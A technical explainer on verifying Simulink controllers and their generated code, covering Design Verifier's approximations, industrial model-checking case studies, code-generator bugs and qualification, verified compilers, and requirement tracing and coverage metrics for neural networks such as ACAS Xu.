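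The effect is usually tiny, but logic can magnify it. Imagine a timer that adds 0.1 at each step and sounds an alarm when the total equals 1. In exact fractions, the alarm sounds at the tenth step. In 64-bit arithmetic, ten additions give 0.9999999999999999, the eleventh gives about 1.1, and the alarm never sounds. An analysis that treats 0.1 as exactly one tenth could go wrong in two ways:

- It could find a counterexample to the true property "the alarm never sounds". Design Verifier replays counterexamples in simulation, so it would notice that this one fails and report the property as undecided.
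- It could prove the false property "the alarm sounds by the tenth step". A proof supplies no run to replay, so the words "under approximation" would be the user's only warning.

MathWorks' *Understanding Result Approximations* gives an example of a harmless approximation. A model computes 1/3 and 2/3, and the conversion to fractions leads to a counterexample that fails in simulation. Turning on an option for additional analysis, which reduces the use of fractions, changes the verdict from undecided to valid.

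Lookup tables cause a similar problem. For a table with two inputs, Simulink interpolates between the stored points with a curved surface, which Design Verifier replaces with flat planes. If the four corners of a cell hold 0, 0, 0 and 1, no plane passes through all four, so the analysed table differs from the real one somewhere in the cell. Design Verifier may also move the stored points of integer tables to space them evenly.

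Design Verifier "stubs" a block it does not support, letting the block's output take any value. This over-approximation cannot by itself produce a false proof, because the block's true output is among the values allowed. But it can produce counterexamples that depend on impossible outputs, such as a negative result from an exponential. In NASA's study of the Lockheed Martin problems, Mavridou and colleagues constrained the outputs instead. They replaced each block computing x = √y with the conditions x · x = y and x ≥ 0, and replaced trigonometric functions with bounds on their values.

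The square-root conditions contain a product of two unknowns, which is itself difficult. MathWorks' *Logical Operations* states that Design Verifier supports floating-point multiplication only if one operand is constant, and division only if the divisor is constant. The cruise control meets this restriction because its gains are fixed at 2 and 0.5, but a controller that multiplied speed by a measured slope would violate it. MathWorks' *Resolve Undecided Objective Statuses Resulting from Model Complexity* suggests narrowing the ranges of inputs, or limiting them to a few discrete values, so that the tool can treat the product as linear. The proof then covers only those inputs.

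Long delays in a model can exhaust the analysis time limit even when the arithmetic is easy. Each value of a counter is a separate state, so a ten-minute timer running at ten steps a second adds 6,000 states and makes some counterexamples thousands of steps long.

### Where the method has worked

The best industrial results come from logic that involves few numbers. Miller and colleagues at Rockwell Collins, an avionics maker, built a translator from Simulink to several model checkers. Their largest success was with the Window Manager, the part of a cockpit display system that decides what appears on which screen and reroutes critical information when a component fails. Its five parts contain 16,117 basic blocks, and the largest has about 10³⁷ reachable states. Because all its signals are true-or-false values or choices from a short list, the team could use NuSMV, a checker that stores huge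 sets of states compactly as binary decision diagrams. The team checked 563 properties and found 98 errors in early versions. By the end of the project, the developers were rerunning the checks after every design change.

A second project compared model checking with testing on a drone's redundancy logic, which handles failures among duplicated parts. One team checked 62 properties and found 12 errors, while another wrote tests from the same requirements and found none. The comparison is somewhat biased towards model checking, because the testers spent only about half as much time and their testing was not comprehensive. Of the 12 errors, three concerned requirements that the software did not yet implement, one was redundant, and none was in the two classes that can affect safety of flight. Still, several involved near-simultaneous failures that tests would be unlikely to trigger.

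The third Rockwell Collins case is closest to Design Verifier because it used Prover Plug-In. The drone's effector blender turns flight commands into movements of six control surfaces by repeatedly manipulating a matrix of floating-point numbers. Prover had no procedure for such numbers, so the team converted them to integers and lost precision. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that this made the results unsound. They used the checks to find bugs, since they could confirm any error in the original model, and they found five. The actual requirements concerned the blender and the aircraft together, which the checker couldn't handle, so the team proved only that commands stayed within computed limits.

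### Two studies of the same problems

Legal restrictions make it hard to find success rates for Design Verifier itself. Nejati, Gaaloul and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Model Testing and Model Checking for Finding Requirements Violations*, say that the MathWorks licence prevents them from publishing empirical comparisons with the company's products. Mavridou and colleagues (2020), a NASA team, give the same reason for leaving Design Verifier's results out of their tables. Both teams published results for other tools that use similar methods. Nejati and colleagues used QVTrace, a commercial checker, and Mavridou and colleagues used Kind 2.

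QVTrace proved 41 of 92 requirements and found violations of 23. Kind 2 analysed 64 requirements, proved 23, refuted 23 and left 18 undecided after a two-hour limit. Ten of Nejati and colleagues' eleven models match the Lockheed Martin problems, though the lists of requirements differ. The next table counts proofs, refutations and requirements without a verdict:

| Model | QVTrace: proved / refuted / no verdict | Kind 2: proved / refuted / no verdict |
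|---|---|---|
| Autopilot mode logic (FSM) | 7 / 6 / 0 | 7 / 6 / 0 |
| Triple-sensor monitor | 3 / 1 / 0 | 5 / 1 / 0 |
| Integrator | 2 / 2 / 1 | 2 / 1 / 0 |
| Airspeed monitor | 2 / 0 / 0 | 2 / 1 / 0 |
| Rotation matrices | 8 / 0 / 0 | 1 / 6 / 0 |
| Control regulators | 0 / 9 / 1 | 1 / 5 / 4 |
| Drone guidance | 0 / 2 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 7 |
| Effector blender | 0 / 0 / 3 | 0 / 0 / 3 |
| Beaver autopilot | 0 / 0 / 11 | 5 / 3 / 5 |
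| Neural network | 0 / 0 / 2 | 0 / 0 / 4 |
| Two liquid tanks | 19 / 3 / 10 | not included |

Size does not explain the pattern. Neither tool could handle the effector blender here, which has fewer than 100 blocks, whereas Rockwell Collins handled a model with 16,117. The blender inverts matrices of real numbers, while the mode logic chooses among a few named states.

For the rotation matrices, QVTrace proved every requirement, while Kind 2 refuted six out of seven. The NASA team had replaced the trigonometric functions with bounds, which can create false counterexamples, and the two teams had written their formulas separately. Either could explain the disagreement, so a refuted requirement does not necessarily mean there is a fault.

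The Beaver autopilot shows how dividing a problem can make part of it verifiable. QVTrace could not translate the full simulation until someone removed the wind and replaced continuous mathematics with discrete steps, which changed the model being tested. The NASA team instead attached eight requirements to the roll autopilot alone, and Kind 2 settled each in under a second. The other five requirements concerned the whole aircraft. Kind 2 could not analyse these because the model contains signals that depend on each other within a single time step. Design Verifier returned "undecided", one of the few Design Verifier results the team reported. The tools could therefore check the controller in open loop but not in closed loop.

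### Testing found more violations

Nejati and colleagues also tested the models by guided search. Their program simulates the model, scores how close the simulation came to breaking the requirement, changes the inputs slightly and keeps any change that brings a violation closer. Each search made 150 such attempts, and the team repeated each search 30 times. This found 40 violations, including all 23 that QVTrace found. Lockheed Martin's benchmark contains deliberately planted faults, so the totals cannot be used to estimate how many errors ordinary models have. The research team had a stake in both methods, since it included the developers of the testing method and staff of the company that makes QVTrace.

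Five of the 17 extra violations were in the autopilot, which QVTrace could not translate. The other 12 were among requirements that QVTrace could neither prove nor refute. For 11 requirements in this group, it completed a bounded search and found no violation within about 90 to 260 steps. Judging by the counts for each model, testing found violations of nine of those 11. In the tank model, the violations appeared after roughly 500 to 1,000 steps, because a tank takes time to fill. When the team made the tanks smaller and moved the sensors closer together, QVTrace found the violations too. A bounded search that finds no violation is therefore weak evidence for any system that changes slowly, and Design Verifier's default of 20 steps is much shorter than the searches that missed these violations.

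Model checking was clearly better on the mode logic. QVTrace found all six violations, in an average of 0.18 seconds each, and proved the other seven requirements. The testing program also found all six, but two of them turned up in only one run out of 30, and each run took several minutes. A team with a smaller budget would probably have missed them. Nejati and colleagues recommend trying the model checker first, since it is quick when it works, and then testing whatever remains. Together, the two methods settled 81 of the 92 requirements.

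Some researchers have published results for Design Verifier despite the licence, and their results are consistent with this account. In *Fast Automatic Verification of Large-Scale Systems with Lookup Tables*, submitted to a conference in 2017, Arichega, Dathathri and colleagues report that Design Verifier could not verify an adaptive cruise control with lookup tables. Each table entry is a separate case, and chained tables multiply the cases. They estimate that one small production component has more than 10⁵⁰ cases, which would take a million processor cores about 10³⁴ years to check. They instead fit a simple function f to each table and find an error margin ε such that the table always lies between f − ε and f + ε. A proof that holds for the whole band also holds for the table. Ishii and colleagues (2022) compared their own tool with Design Verifier and CoCoSim on nine artificial and industrial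 models. Their tool verified most of the properties, including some that the other two could not.

### Checking the checker

A "valid" verdict also depends on whether Design Verifier interprets each block exactly as the simulator does. This is difficult because a block's output can depend on how it handles overflow and when it rounds. An 8-bit signed integer holds values from −128 to 127, so 127 × 2 gives −2 if the block lets numbers wrap around and 127 if it caps them. A block set to compute 1 ÷ 3 × 12 in such integers gives 4, although rounding after the division would give 0. The official documentation often leaves such cases unclear.

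In their 2026 study, Ishii and colleagues tested whether Design Verifier agrees with the simulator on ten types of block. Each test model contained one block and a fixed input signal. They recorded the simulator's output, then had the proof tool check that the block always gives exactly that output. Design Verifier passed 94 percent of the tests in its 2020 release and 96 percent in R2025b. The failures include timeouts and error messages as well as corner cases, so the share of wrong verdicts in R2025b is below 4 percent. The researchers' own checker passed every test, but they had used the tests to fix many bugs in it.

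These models each had a single block and known inputs, which made them among the easiest problems for a proof tool. Ishii and colleagues also note that the release notes for almost every version of Design Verifier list fixes for bugs that could have led to incorrect results. An engineer who relies on an old proof therefore has reason to rerun it when a new version comes out, even if the diagram hasn't changed.

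## Generating the code and checking that it matches the model

A proof about a Simulink diagram protects a driver only if the program in the car computes what the diagram computes. MathWorks' Embedded Coder generates this program from the diagram as production code in C or C++. In its documentation for release R2026a, *Embedded Coder*, MathWorks warns that generated code might compile and run but still give wrong answers.

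### A small diagram in C

The small model used earlier to explain proofs limits its input i to the range from −1 to 1, then adds 0.9 times its own previous output. In Simulink it needs four main blocks: Saturation, Gain, Unit Delay and Sum. In simplified form, the generated code for one time step looks like this:

```c
/* Saturate: '<Root>/Limit' */
if (i > 1.0)        { u = 1.0; }
else if (i < -1.0)  { u = -1.0; }
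else                { u = i; }

/* Sum: '<Root>/Add' incorporates:
 *  Gain: '<Root>/Gain'
 *  UnitDelay: '<Root>/Delay' */
y = 0.9 * delay_state + u;

/* Update for UnitDelay: '<Root>/Delay' */
delay_state = y;
```

The variable `delay_state` keeps its value from one time step to the next, and a separate function sets it to 0 at the start. The diagram doesn't list its blocks in execution order, so the generator has to find an order in which the code reads the Delay block's old value before overwriting it.

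Comments in the generated code link it to the diagram. According to MathWorks' *Trace Simulink Model Elements in Generated Code*, an engineer can click a block name in a comment to highlight the block, or select a block and jump to its code. Some blocks produce no code because they only organise the drawing or because the generator optimised them away. MathWorks' *Customize Traceability Reports* describes a report that accounts for these blocks, and notes that even a relatively small model can produce hundreds of lines.

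DO-331, the aviation supplement on models, requires applicants to show that the code traces to the model and complies with it, according to MathWorks' *Qualified Code Verification*. The links help with tracing but can't show compliance, because the comment would still point to the Gain block if the generator had written 0.8 instead of 0.9.

### Running the model and the code side by side

In back-to-back testing, engineers feed the same inputs to the model and the code and compare the outputs. The model's outputs serve as the expected results, so nobody has to work them out by hand. Engineers usually start with a software-in-the-loop test, which runs the code on their own computer. A processor-in-the-loop test repeats the comparison on the type of processor used in the vehicle, which also tests the compiler for that processor. Rounding may make the outputs differ in their last digits, so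 engineers set a tolerance.

The result depends on which inputs the engineers choose. If every test of the small model uses an input of 0.5, the first two branches of the `if` statement never run. Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests run. Covering every branch takes at least three input values: one above 1, one below −1 and one in between.

Tests that run every branch can still miss errors when a decision combines several conditions. Suppose the cruise control goes to standby if the driver presses the brake or the car is too slow. A test with only the brake pressed and another with neither condition true would cover both outcomes, but both would pass even if the code generator had left out the speed condition.

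Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) closes this gap. It requires tests showing that each condition can change the outcome on its own:

| Test | Brake pressed | Too slow | Standby |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no |
| 2 | yes | no | yes |
| 3 | no | yes | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the brake, and tests 1 and 3 only in the speed. A decision with n independent conditions needs at least n + 1 tests, so ten conditions need at least 11, whereas testing every combination would take 1,024. DO-178C requires MC/DC at Level A, the highest software level.

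MathWorks' Simulink Coverage measures MC/DC on both the model and the generated code, according to Rapita Systems' *Model-based software testing*. If the tests exercise the whole model but leave some of the code unexecuted, the generator may have added logic that the diagram does not show, a problem that comparing outputs would miss. MathWorks' *What can Simulink Code Inspector do for you?* (2014) acknowledges that processor-in-the-loop tests will not necessarily prove the absence of unintended code.

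### Reading the code without running it

Simulink Code Inspector compares the generated code with the model and reports whether their structures are equivalent. It should therefore catch a gain of 0.8 in the code where the model has 0.9, whatever inputs the testers chose. MathWorks makes both the inspector and Embedded Coder but built them independently, so they are less likely to contain the same error. Its engineers could still misunderstand a block in the same way twice. The inspector supports only a restricted set of Simulink features, so engineers must keep their models within that set.

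Polyspace, which is also one of Design Verifier's engines, can check the C code for overflow, division by zero, out-of-bounds array access and uninitialised variables. This is useful where generated code meets handwritten code that the diagram doesn't include. But Polyspace does not compare the code with the diagram, so it would not flag a mistaken multiplication by 0.8, because that is valid C.

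### What random models revealed about Simulink

Researchers have searched for errors in Simulink itself by generating large numbers of random models. *Automatically Finding Bugs in a Commercial Cyber-Physical System Development Tool Chain* (Chowdhury, Mohian and colleagues, 2018) describes a generator called SLforge, designed to imitate a collection of 391 public models. The researchers simulated each model in Normal mode and in Accelerator mode, which converts some blocks to code for speed. The two modes should give the same results.

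In about five months, the team sent MathWorks 12 reports. MathWorks confirmed ten as bugs, eight of them new. Most were mismatches between Simulink's behaviour and its specifications, such as a controller block that accepted integers although its documentation allowed only floating-point inputs. One bug made Simulink hang on large models. None of the ten silently produced wrong signals in a model that ran normally.

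*SLEMI* (Chowdhury, Shrestha and colleagues, 2020) changed existing models in ways that should not affect the output for the chosen inputs, such as removing blocks from a branch that those inputs never activate. This found nine confirmed bugs in under 200 processor-hours, including three that MathWorks already knew about. SLforge found only two of the nine in over 300 hours. Eight of the bugs appeared while Simulink was compiling a model, when an engineer would probably notice them. The ninth produced a wrong output. The Unary Minus block, which computes −x, gave different results in the two simulation modes for very small inputs. MathWorks fixed this bug in R2019a.

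Both studies compared simulations and did not test Embedded Coder's production code. *Partition Based Differential Testing for Finding Embedded Code Generation Bugs in Simulink* (Jiang, Cheng and colleagues) tested the generated code. Its tool, MOPART, starts with a random model of 100 blocks and moves some of them into a subsystem, which should not change what the model computes. It then generates code from both versions, compares the outputs, and counts relative differences above 0.1%.

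In two weeks of testing on R2022a, MOPART found 102 mismatches, which the team reduced to 11 distinct bugs that MathWorks confirmed. Ordinary software-in-the-loop testing of 1,248 random models found 60 mismatches in the same time. The 11 bugs look more serious than those in the simulator, because several produced wrong values without any warning. Some need extreme inputs. A Sine Wave block went wrong for numbers around 10¹⁷, and another block mishandled "not a number", the value a computer stores for an undefined result. But Unary Minus, an ordinary block, lost data when placed inside nested subsystems. Jiang and colleagues accept that random models may differ from the ones engineers build.

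MathWorks still finds such errors. Its *Bug Fixes in R2026b Prerelease*, updated in June 2026, includes incorrect code for some models with a Unit Delay block. Another entry is the incorrect cancellation of a negative factor in an inequality, which could turn −2x < 4 into x < −2. The list isn't enough to calculate a failure rate, because it doesn't show how many real models each bug affected, and many of the bugs occur only with an unusual combination of settings.

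### Qualifying the generator or checking its output

Tool qualification provides evidence that a project can trust a tool. DO-178C requires it when a project uses a tool to replace, reduce or automate a required activity and does not verify the tool's output. A companion standard, DO-330, describes the work required at each of five levels, from TQL-1 (the strictest) to TQL-5.

The required tool qualification level (TQL) depends on the harm the tool could cause. A code generator can put an error into the aircraft's software, so at Level A it needs TQL-1. A checking tool can only miss an error that is already there, so it normally needs TQL-5. It needs TQL-4 at the two highest software levels if the project also uses the tool's results to justify cutting other work.

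A project can therefore use a qualified generator and skip the checks on its code, or use an unqualified generator and check everything it produces. MathWorks supports the second approach. Its *Products Supported by DO Qualification Kit*, which covers releases up to R2026b, lists Design Verifier, Simulink Coverage, Code Inspector and Polyspace Code Prover as verification tools, but does not list the code generator, Embedded Coder.

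MathWorks' *DO Qualification Kit (for DO-178 and DO-254)* supplies plans, tool requirements and test cases, but says it does not "prequalify" any tool. Each project has to show that the tool suits its purpose and works in the project's own installation. The kit can also have gaps. In R2026b, for example, MathWorks fixed Code Inspector tests that had left out one of the blocks.

SCADE, a competing product from Ansys, takes the other approach. Its diagrams correspond to a language similar to Lustre, in which every variable is a stream with one value per time step. According to Ansys, a certification kit provides the evidence needed to qualify SCADE's code generator, KCG, at TQL-1. Ansys' *Efficient Verification of Safe Space Software with ECSS-E-ST-40C and ECSS-Q-ST-80C* explains that users can then skip verifying the source code, as long as they do not modify it. The project still has to trust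 the C compiler, and Ansys sells a separate kit that tests the compiler on representative code.

Ansys, now part of Synopsys, is still developing the product. *Advancing Embedded Software With 2026 R1 SCADE and Scade One Solutions* (Carter, 2026) announces a new version of the code generator. The newer Scade One can also import Simulink and Stateflow models, so a team could design a controller in Simulink and generate its code in Scade One. A proof from Design Verifier would then apply only to the original model, and the team would need evidence that the imported version behaves the same way.

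Qualifying the generator saves each project a lot of work, but the vendor has to produce new evidence when the generator changes. Checking the output takes more work per project but lets MathWorks change Embedded Coder with each release. For a single program, a thorough independent check is probably at least as convincing as a qualified generator, because it examines the code that will run.

### Compilers with a proof

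A compiler can also come with a mathematical proof that it translates every program correctly. CompCert has such a proof for its translation from C to assembly, the readable form of a processor's instructions. Vélus extends this proof to Lustre. *The CoCompiler* (2025) describes Vélus's formal definition of what Lustre programs mean and its proof, checked by the proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq), that the compiled code implements them.

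In the version of Lustre that Vélus accepts, the small model is essentially one equation:

y = 0.9 * (0.0 fby y) + limit(i)

The operator "fby" means "followed by", so the expression in brackets is 0 at the first step and the previous y afterwards. Vélus first simplifies the program's equations, then replaces the streams with stored states and transitions between them. It translates the result into another intermediate language and then into Clight, a simplified form of C, which CompCert turns into assembly. Each translation has its own proof. Together, the proofs give a theorem relating the original Lustre program to the assembly code, according to *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026).

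This is much stronger evidence than a test suite because it covers every program the compiler accepts, but it takes a lot of work to produce. According to the same 2026 report, adapting Vélus to Copilot, a similar language for writing runtime monitors, would be difficult, and building a verified compiler from scratch would take considerable resources.

A correctness theorem needs an exact definition of the source language, but Chowdhury, Shrestha and colleagues point out that Simulink has no complete, formal and current public specification. Some of its rules exist only in the product's code. Outsiders therefore can't even state the theorem for all of Simulink, although they could define and verify a small subset. Vélus is a research compiler, so an aircraft maker choosing a tool today would more likely compare Embedded Coder with SCADE.

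### Code generated from a network

A trained network is easier to translate than most diagrams. Its layers become loops of multiplications and additions. In the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, for example, a typical hidden layer takes 50 numbers from the previous layer and produces 50 more:

```c
for (j = 0; j < 50; j++) {
    sum = B[j];
    for (k = 0; k < 50; k++) {
        sum += W[j][k] * in[k];
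    }
    out[j] = (sum > 0.0f) ? sum : 0.0f;
}
```

The last line inside the outer loop is the ReLU. One ACAS Xu network needs 13,000 multiplications per input, and its weights and biases take up about 53 kilobytes in 32-bit format. Retraining changes the numbers in W and B but not the loops, so engineers can review the code's structure once and reuse it. Back-to-back testing also works, with the training software supplying the expected outputs. However, covering every branch of these loops reveals little about what the network has learned.

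The fixed loops also make timing easier to predict. A controller must finish within its time step, so engineers need its worst-case execution time, the longest it can take to run on a given processor. Aviation and automotive certification both require this figure, and Rapita Systems notes that MathWorks' basic profiling features do not determine it.

*Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures* (Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues, 2026) addresses both the translation of a network into code and the code's timing. ACETONE reads a trained network and writes C code layer by layer, with fixed memory for the results. The code is meant to match the training software's outputs to within numerical error. The new version can divide the layers among several processor cores, adding code that makes one core wait for another's results.

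They tested it on a network based on GoogLeNet, an image classifier far larger than ACAS Xu. The analysis tool OTAWA bounded the execution time at 29.0 billion cycles on one core and 26.8 billion on four, a gain of 8 percent. The gain was small because two early layers account for about 83 percent of the single-core total, and the schedule could not divide them between cores. In the part of the network with parallel branches, the bound fell by 46 percent. On a four-core processor, the measured gain was also 8 percent overall. In the parallel part it was 31 percent, less than the bound predicted, partly because cores had to wait for each other.

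OTAWA did not support the real processor, so the team calculated the bounds for a different one, and the measurements can't show whether those bounds are accurate. At a billion cycles per second, 29 billion cycles would take 29 seconds, which is far too slow for most control tasks. An ACAS Xu network runs only once a second and, even at 100 cycles per multiplication, would need about 1.3 million cycles, or roughly a thousandth of a second at the same speed.

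Generated network code can still be wrong. MathWorks' list of fixes for R2026b includes a fault in softmax, which converts scores into proportions that add up to 1. For some arrangements of the data, the generated code could give different results from MATLAB. Rounding is also a concern, both in generated code and in proofs about networks, because adding the same 50 products in a different order can change the last digits of the sum. When two ACAS Xu advisories have close scores, this could change which one is chosen, so a back-to-back test should compare the chosen advisory as well as the scores.

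## Tracing and testing a neural network drawn as blocks

An engineer can draw a neural network in Simulink like any other function, and one of Lockheed Martin's ten challenge problems is such a drawing. The network has two inputs, x and y, two hidden layers and one output, z, and takes up about 700 blocks. It comes with a table of reference values. Under requirement NN-004, as Mavridou and colleagues formalised it, the following must hold for the first 200 seconds:

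(x = xₜ ∧ y = yₜ) ⇒ |zₜ − z| ≤ 0.01

Here xₜ, yₜ and zₜ are values from the table.

The proof tools of the time could not settle this. In 2020, the NASA team tried to check four requirements for the network with Kind 2 and the R2019b release of Design Verifier, and neither tool returned an answer for any of them. Nejati and colleagues had tried two requirements with QVTrace in 2019. It stopped after 32.6 minutes on one and 14.1 minutes on the other, without completing a one-step search. A feedforward network stores nothing between steps, so checking one step is enough, and the difficulty must have come from the arithmetic. Guided testing, with about 4,500 attempts per requirement, found no violation.

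Even a proof of NN-004 would establish little. The formula applies only when the inputs match a row of the table, so an engineer could settle it by simulating every row, and a network that was badly wrong between two rows would still pass. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Claviere, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) calls example data a "pointwise, non-comprehensive specification". Aviation practice divides a system's requirements among its components until each has a correct and complete specification, which the paper argues is impossible for a network specified only by examples. The gaps between examples can affect safety. For the ACAS Xu tables, MathWorks warns that a wrong choice of interpolation between grid points can result in collisions.

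### Whether Design Verifier can analyse networks now

Those results are six and seven years old, and MathWorks has since added blocks made for neural networks. Its *List of Deep Learning Layer Blocks and Subsystems* describes a function that turns a trained network into a diagram with one block or subsystem per layer. It recommends these blocks for networks with few learnable parameters that will run on embedded hardware.

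MathWorks' *Unsupported Simulink Blocks in Analysis*, for release R2026b, does not mention the layer blocks, which leaves open whether Design Verifier can analyse them. An older list, MathWorks' *Supported and Unsupported Simulink Blocks in Simulink Design Verifier*, marks addition, multiplication and maximum blocks as supported. A ReLU layer needs only these blocks, and because its weights are constants, it meets the tool's restriction on floating-point multiplication. An engineer could therefore draw a small ReLU network from supported blocks, but the analysis may not finish, because "supported" means only that the tool accepts a block.

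If Design Verifier stubbed a layer block instead, it could prove nothing about the network's advice, because it ignores the behaviour of stubbed blocks (MathWorks, *Supported and Unsupported Simulink Blocks*).

MathWorks' *R2026b Prerelease at a Glance* announces that Design Verifier can spread its analysis over several processor cores and gives more precise results for floating-point models, but it does not mention neural networks. MathWorks' *AI Verification* describes a separate product for proofs about networks and an interface to α,β-CROWN, a verifier built for networks. MathWorks uses the separate product in its ACAS Xu example, so an engineer should probably not plan on using Design Verifier for the network itself.

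### Requirement links in the ACAS Xu example

MathWorks published *Integrate ACAS Xu Neural Networks into Simulink* with release R2026a. The example covers the steps from importing the 45 ACAS Xu networks to simulating them, including linking requirements. According to MathWorks, an engineer can use the layer blocks to trace requirements to individual operations inside a network and to the generated code.

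The lower half of that chain is useful because a reviewer can trace a line of C to the layer that produced it, which helps to show that the code follows the diagram. The upper half, from the requirements to the layers, is much weaker, as the links in the example show. Most of these links come from MathWorks' *Define and Verify AI Constituent Requirements for ACAS Xu Neural Networks*, and the last row of this table comes from MathWorks' *Define and Verify AI System Requirements for ACAS Xu Neural Networks*.

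| Requirement | What it links to | What a reviewer can check there |
|---|---|---|
| One network for each of the 45 combinations of τ and previous advisory | Line 21 of the import function | That the function loads a separate network for each combination |
| Each network takes five inputs | Line 111 | That the input layer has size 5 |
| Each network returns five outputs | Line 105 | That the output layer has size 5 |
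| Each network satisfies the standard properties that apply to it (186 requirements) | A written justification | Whether the networks seem large enough |
| The aircraft do not collide, from nine starting configurations | The whole ACAS Xu subsystem | That the ownship follows the networks' advice |

The first three requirements concern the architecture, and their links work as they would in any program. If line 111 set the input size to 4, the reviewer would see the error and know to correct it there.

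The 186 performance requirements come from ten properties, φ₁ to φ₁₀, that a competition for network verifiers uses as a benchmark. MathWorks acknowledges that no line of code implements them, but considers them "implemented by justification" because the networks are deep and large enough to be able to satisfy them. Depth and size do not depend on the weights, so all 186 requirements would still count as implemented if someone replaced every weight with a random number. A reviewer can therefore conclude from the justification only that training could have succeeded. The claim that the networks are large enough also needs support, and the best support would be a proof that a trained network of that size satisfies the property.

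The "verified" status depends on tests instead. The performance tests load saved proof results and do not repeat the analysis, so a reviewer also has to confirm that those results were computed for the current weights.

Some of these tests fail. φ₂ requires that "clear of conflict" never be the least likely choice when the intruder is distant and much slower than the ownship. In the counterexample reported for one network, the intruder is 55,950 feet away and flies at 41 feet per second, while the ownship flies at 1,185 feet per second. The output for "clear of conflict" is −1.018, the lowest of the five, and MathWorks treats the lowest output as the least likely choice. But in the networks as Katz and colleagues analysed them, the lowest score marks the preferred advisory. A reviewer would have to confirm that MathWorks' import function reverses the scores, which neither the justification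 nor the three links to code would establish. If the function does not reverse them, "clear of conflict" is the network's first choice at this input, and φ₂ holds there.

If the violation is real, the counterexample does little to help an engineer fix it. In the Beaver autopilot, a counterexample led NASA's team to one block that froze the previous roll angle. In this network, every layer contributed to the five outputs, and no single block is at fault. The engineer can retrain the network, but that could change any of its 13,305 weights, and the engineer would have to repeat every earlier proof about it.

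The nine collision requirements link to a subsystem that contains all 45 networks. MathWorks counts each requirement as implemented if the model lets the ownship follow the networks' advice, whatever that advice is, and as verified if the aircraft stay at least 500 feet apart in a single simulation. All nine simulations pass. In the simulation where the intruder approaches from the left, the distance never falls below 6,000 feet. The results are encouraging for these nine starting points but provide little evidence about others.

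Tracing still works for the parts of the model that people designed. One subsystem converts metric units to the imperial units the networks take as input. Another rejects advice when the aircraft are outside the operational design domain, the range of conditions the networks are meant for. A reviewer can link each subsystem to a sentence in the requirements and check it.

Engineers can also keep the traceability links above the network. In *Assurance of Machine Learning-Based Aerospace Systems*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2023) studied a flight recorder's backup power supply, which uses two networks to predict the state of its battery. They linked the software requirements to system requirements, and requirements to hazards. But they note that the DO-178C process has no clear approach for components developed from data.

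### Branches that no requirement mentions

Structural coverage is supposed to show when tests have missed something. The cruise control has a branch for "brake pressed" because one of its requirements is about the brake. If no test exercises that branch, nobody has tested the requirement.

Some networks have no branches. A tanh network, for example, uses a smooth S-shaped curve instead of the ReLU, so every input runs every operation in every layer. A single test therefore achieves full coverage, whether or not the network's output is correct.

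Each node in a ReLU network branches on whether its weighted sum is positive. This decision has a single condition, so even MC/DC, the strictest of the usual coverage measures, requires only one case where the sum is positive and one where it is not. In generated code, one line in a loop can handle all 50 nodes of a layer, in which case a single input that leaves some nodes positive and others at zero covers that line completely.

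If each node counts as a separate decision, one ACAS Xu network has 300 decisions and 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations of positive and zero nodes. Many of these combinations are probably impossible, but no test suite could cover more than a tiny fraction of the rest. None of the combinations corresponds to a case in the requirements, which concern distances, speeds and advisories.

The small network that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) has the same mismatch. Its requirement, "the output equals the input", has no separate cases, but the network has two nodes and treats positive and negative numbers differently. Training could have produced another network with ten nodes and the same output. A test suite that covered every branch of the first network might cover only some branches of the second, even though their requirement and behaviour would be identical.

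### Counting neurons instead of branches

Researchers have tried to adapt coverage by counting nodes, which they usually call neurons. *DeepXplore* (2017), by Pei and colleagues, introduced the first such measure. For a set of tests T and a threshold t, neuron coverage is the share of neurons that at least one test pushes above t:

NC(T, t) = |{n : some x in T gives neuron n a value above t}| / |N|

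N is the set of all neurons. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) compares this to statement coverage, which measures how many of a program's statements the tests run. Other researchers soon proposed finer measures. Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, present six and a tool that computes them all. The main ideas are:

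| Measure | What the tests have to do |
|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | Push each neuron above the threshold at least once |
| k-multisection coverage | Divide each neuron's range of values in training into k equal sections and reach every section |
| Boundary coverage | Push each neuron both above and below its range in training |
| Top-k coverage | Make each neuron one of the k most active in its layer |
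| Sign-sign coverage, modelled on MC/DC | For each pair of neurons in adjacent layers, show that a change of sign in the first can independently change the sign of the second |

*Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) describes the MC/DC-inspired group as the state of the art in structural coverage. These measures are harder to satisfy than branch coverage. One ACAS Xu network has 12,500 pairs of neurons in adjacent hidden layers and, with k = 10, 3,000 sections to reach. But unlike ordinary coverage, these measures require choosing values such as the threshold t and the number k, and there is no guidance in the requirements on either.

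### What the experiments found

If neuron coverage measured the quality of a test suite, tests that raise it should be better at exposing faults, and retraining on them should improve the network more. An early study, *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), casts doubt on neuron coverage as such a measure.

*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger test, with nine image classifiers and four datasets, that repeats and extends earlier work by Yan and colleagues. The team generated tests in two ways. DeepHunter changes pixels in an image, or rotates or blurs it, using coverage as a guide. Gradient-based methods ignore coverage and calculate which small pixel changes most increase the network's error. The gradient-based methods exposed more failures. Retraining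 the networks on test sets with higher and higher coverage did not steadily improve their quality.

Yang and colleagues' most telling experiment used only coverage-driven tests. They separated the tests that had raised coverage from those that had not, retrained networks on each group, and found no significant difference in quality. Since both groups came from coverage-driven generation, the comparison isolates the effect of the coverage score. They also report that Harel-Canada and colleagues modified a gradient-based method to favour higher neuron coverage and found that it became worse at finding failures.

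Some evidence supports measuring coverage. Pei and colleagues compared neuron coverage with line coverage on ten random inputs and concluded that neuron coverage was a much better measure of how thorough the tests were. On three networks that read handwritten digits, the full set of 10,000 test images activated only 57.7, 76.4 and 83.6 percent of the neurons, so neuron coverage can show that testing is incomplete. Yang and colleagues found that coverage-driven tests exposed failures that retraining on gradient-based tests could not repair. This supports using both kinds of test, though the result may be due more to how DeepHunter alters images than to the coverage score.

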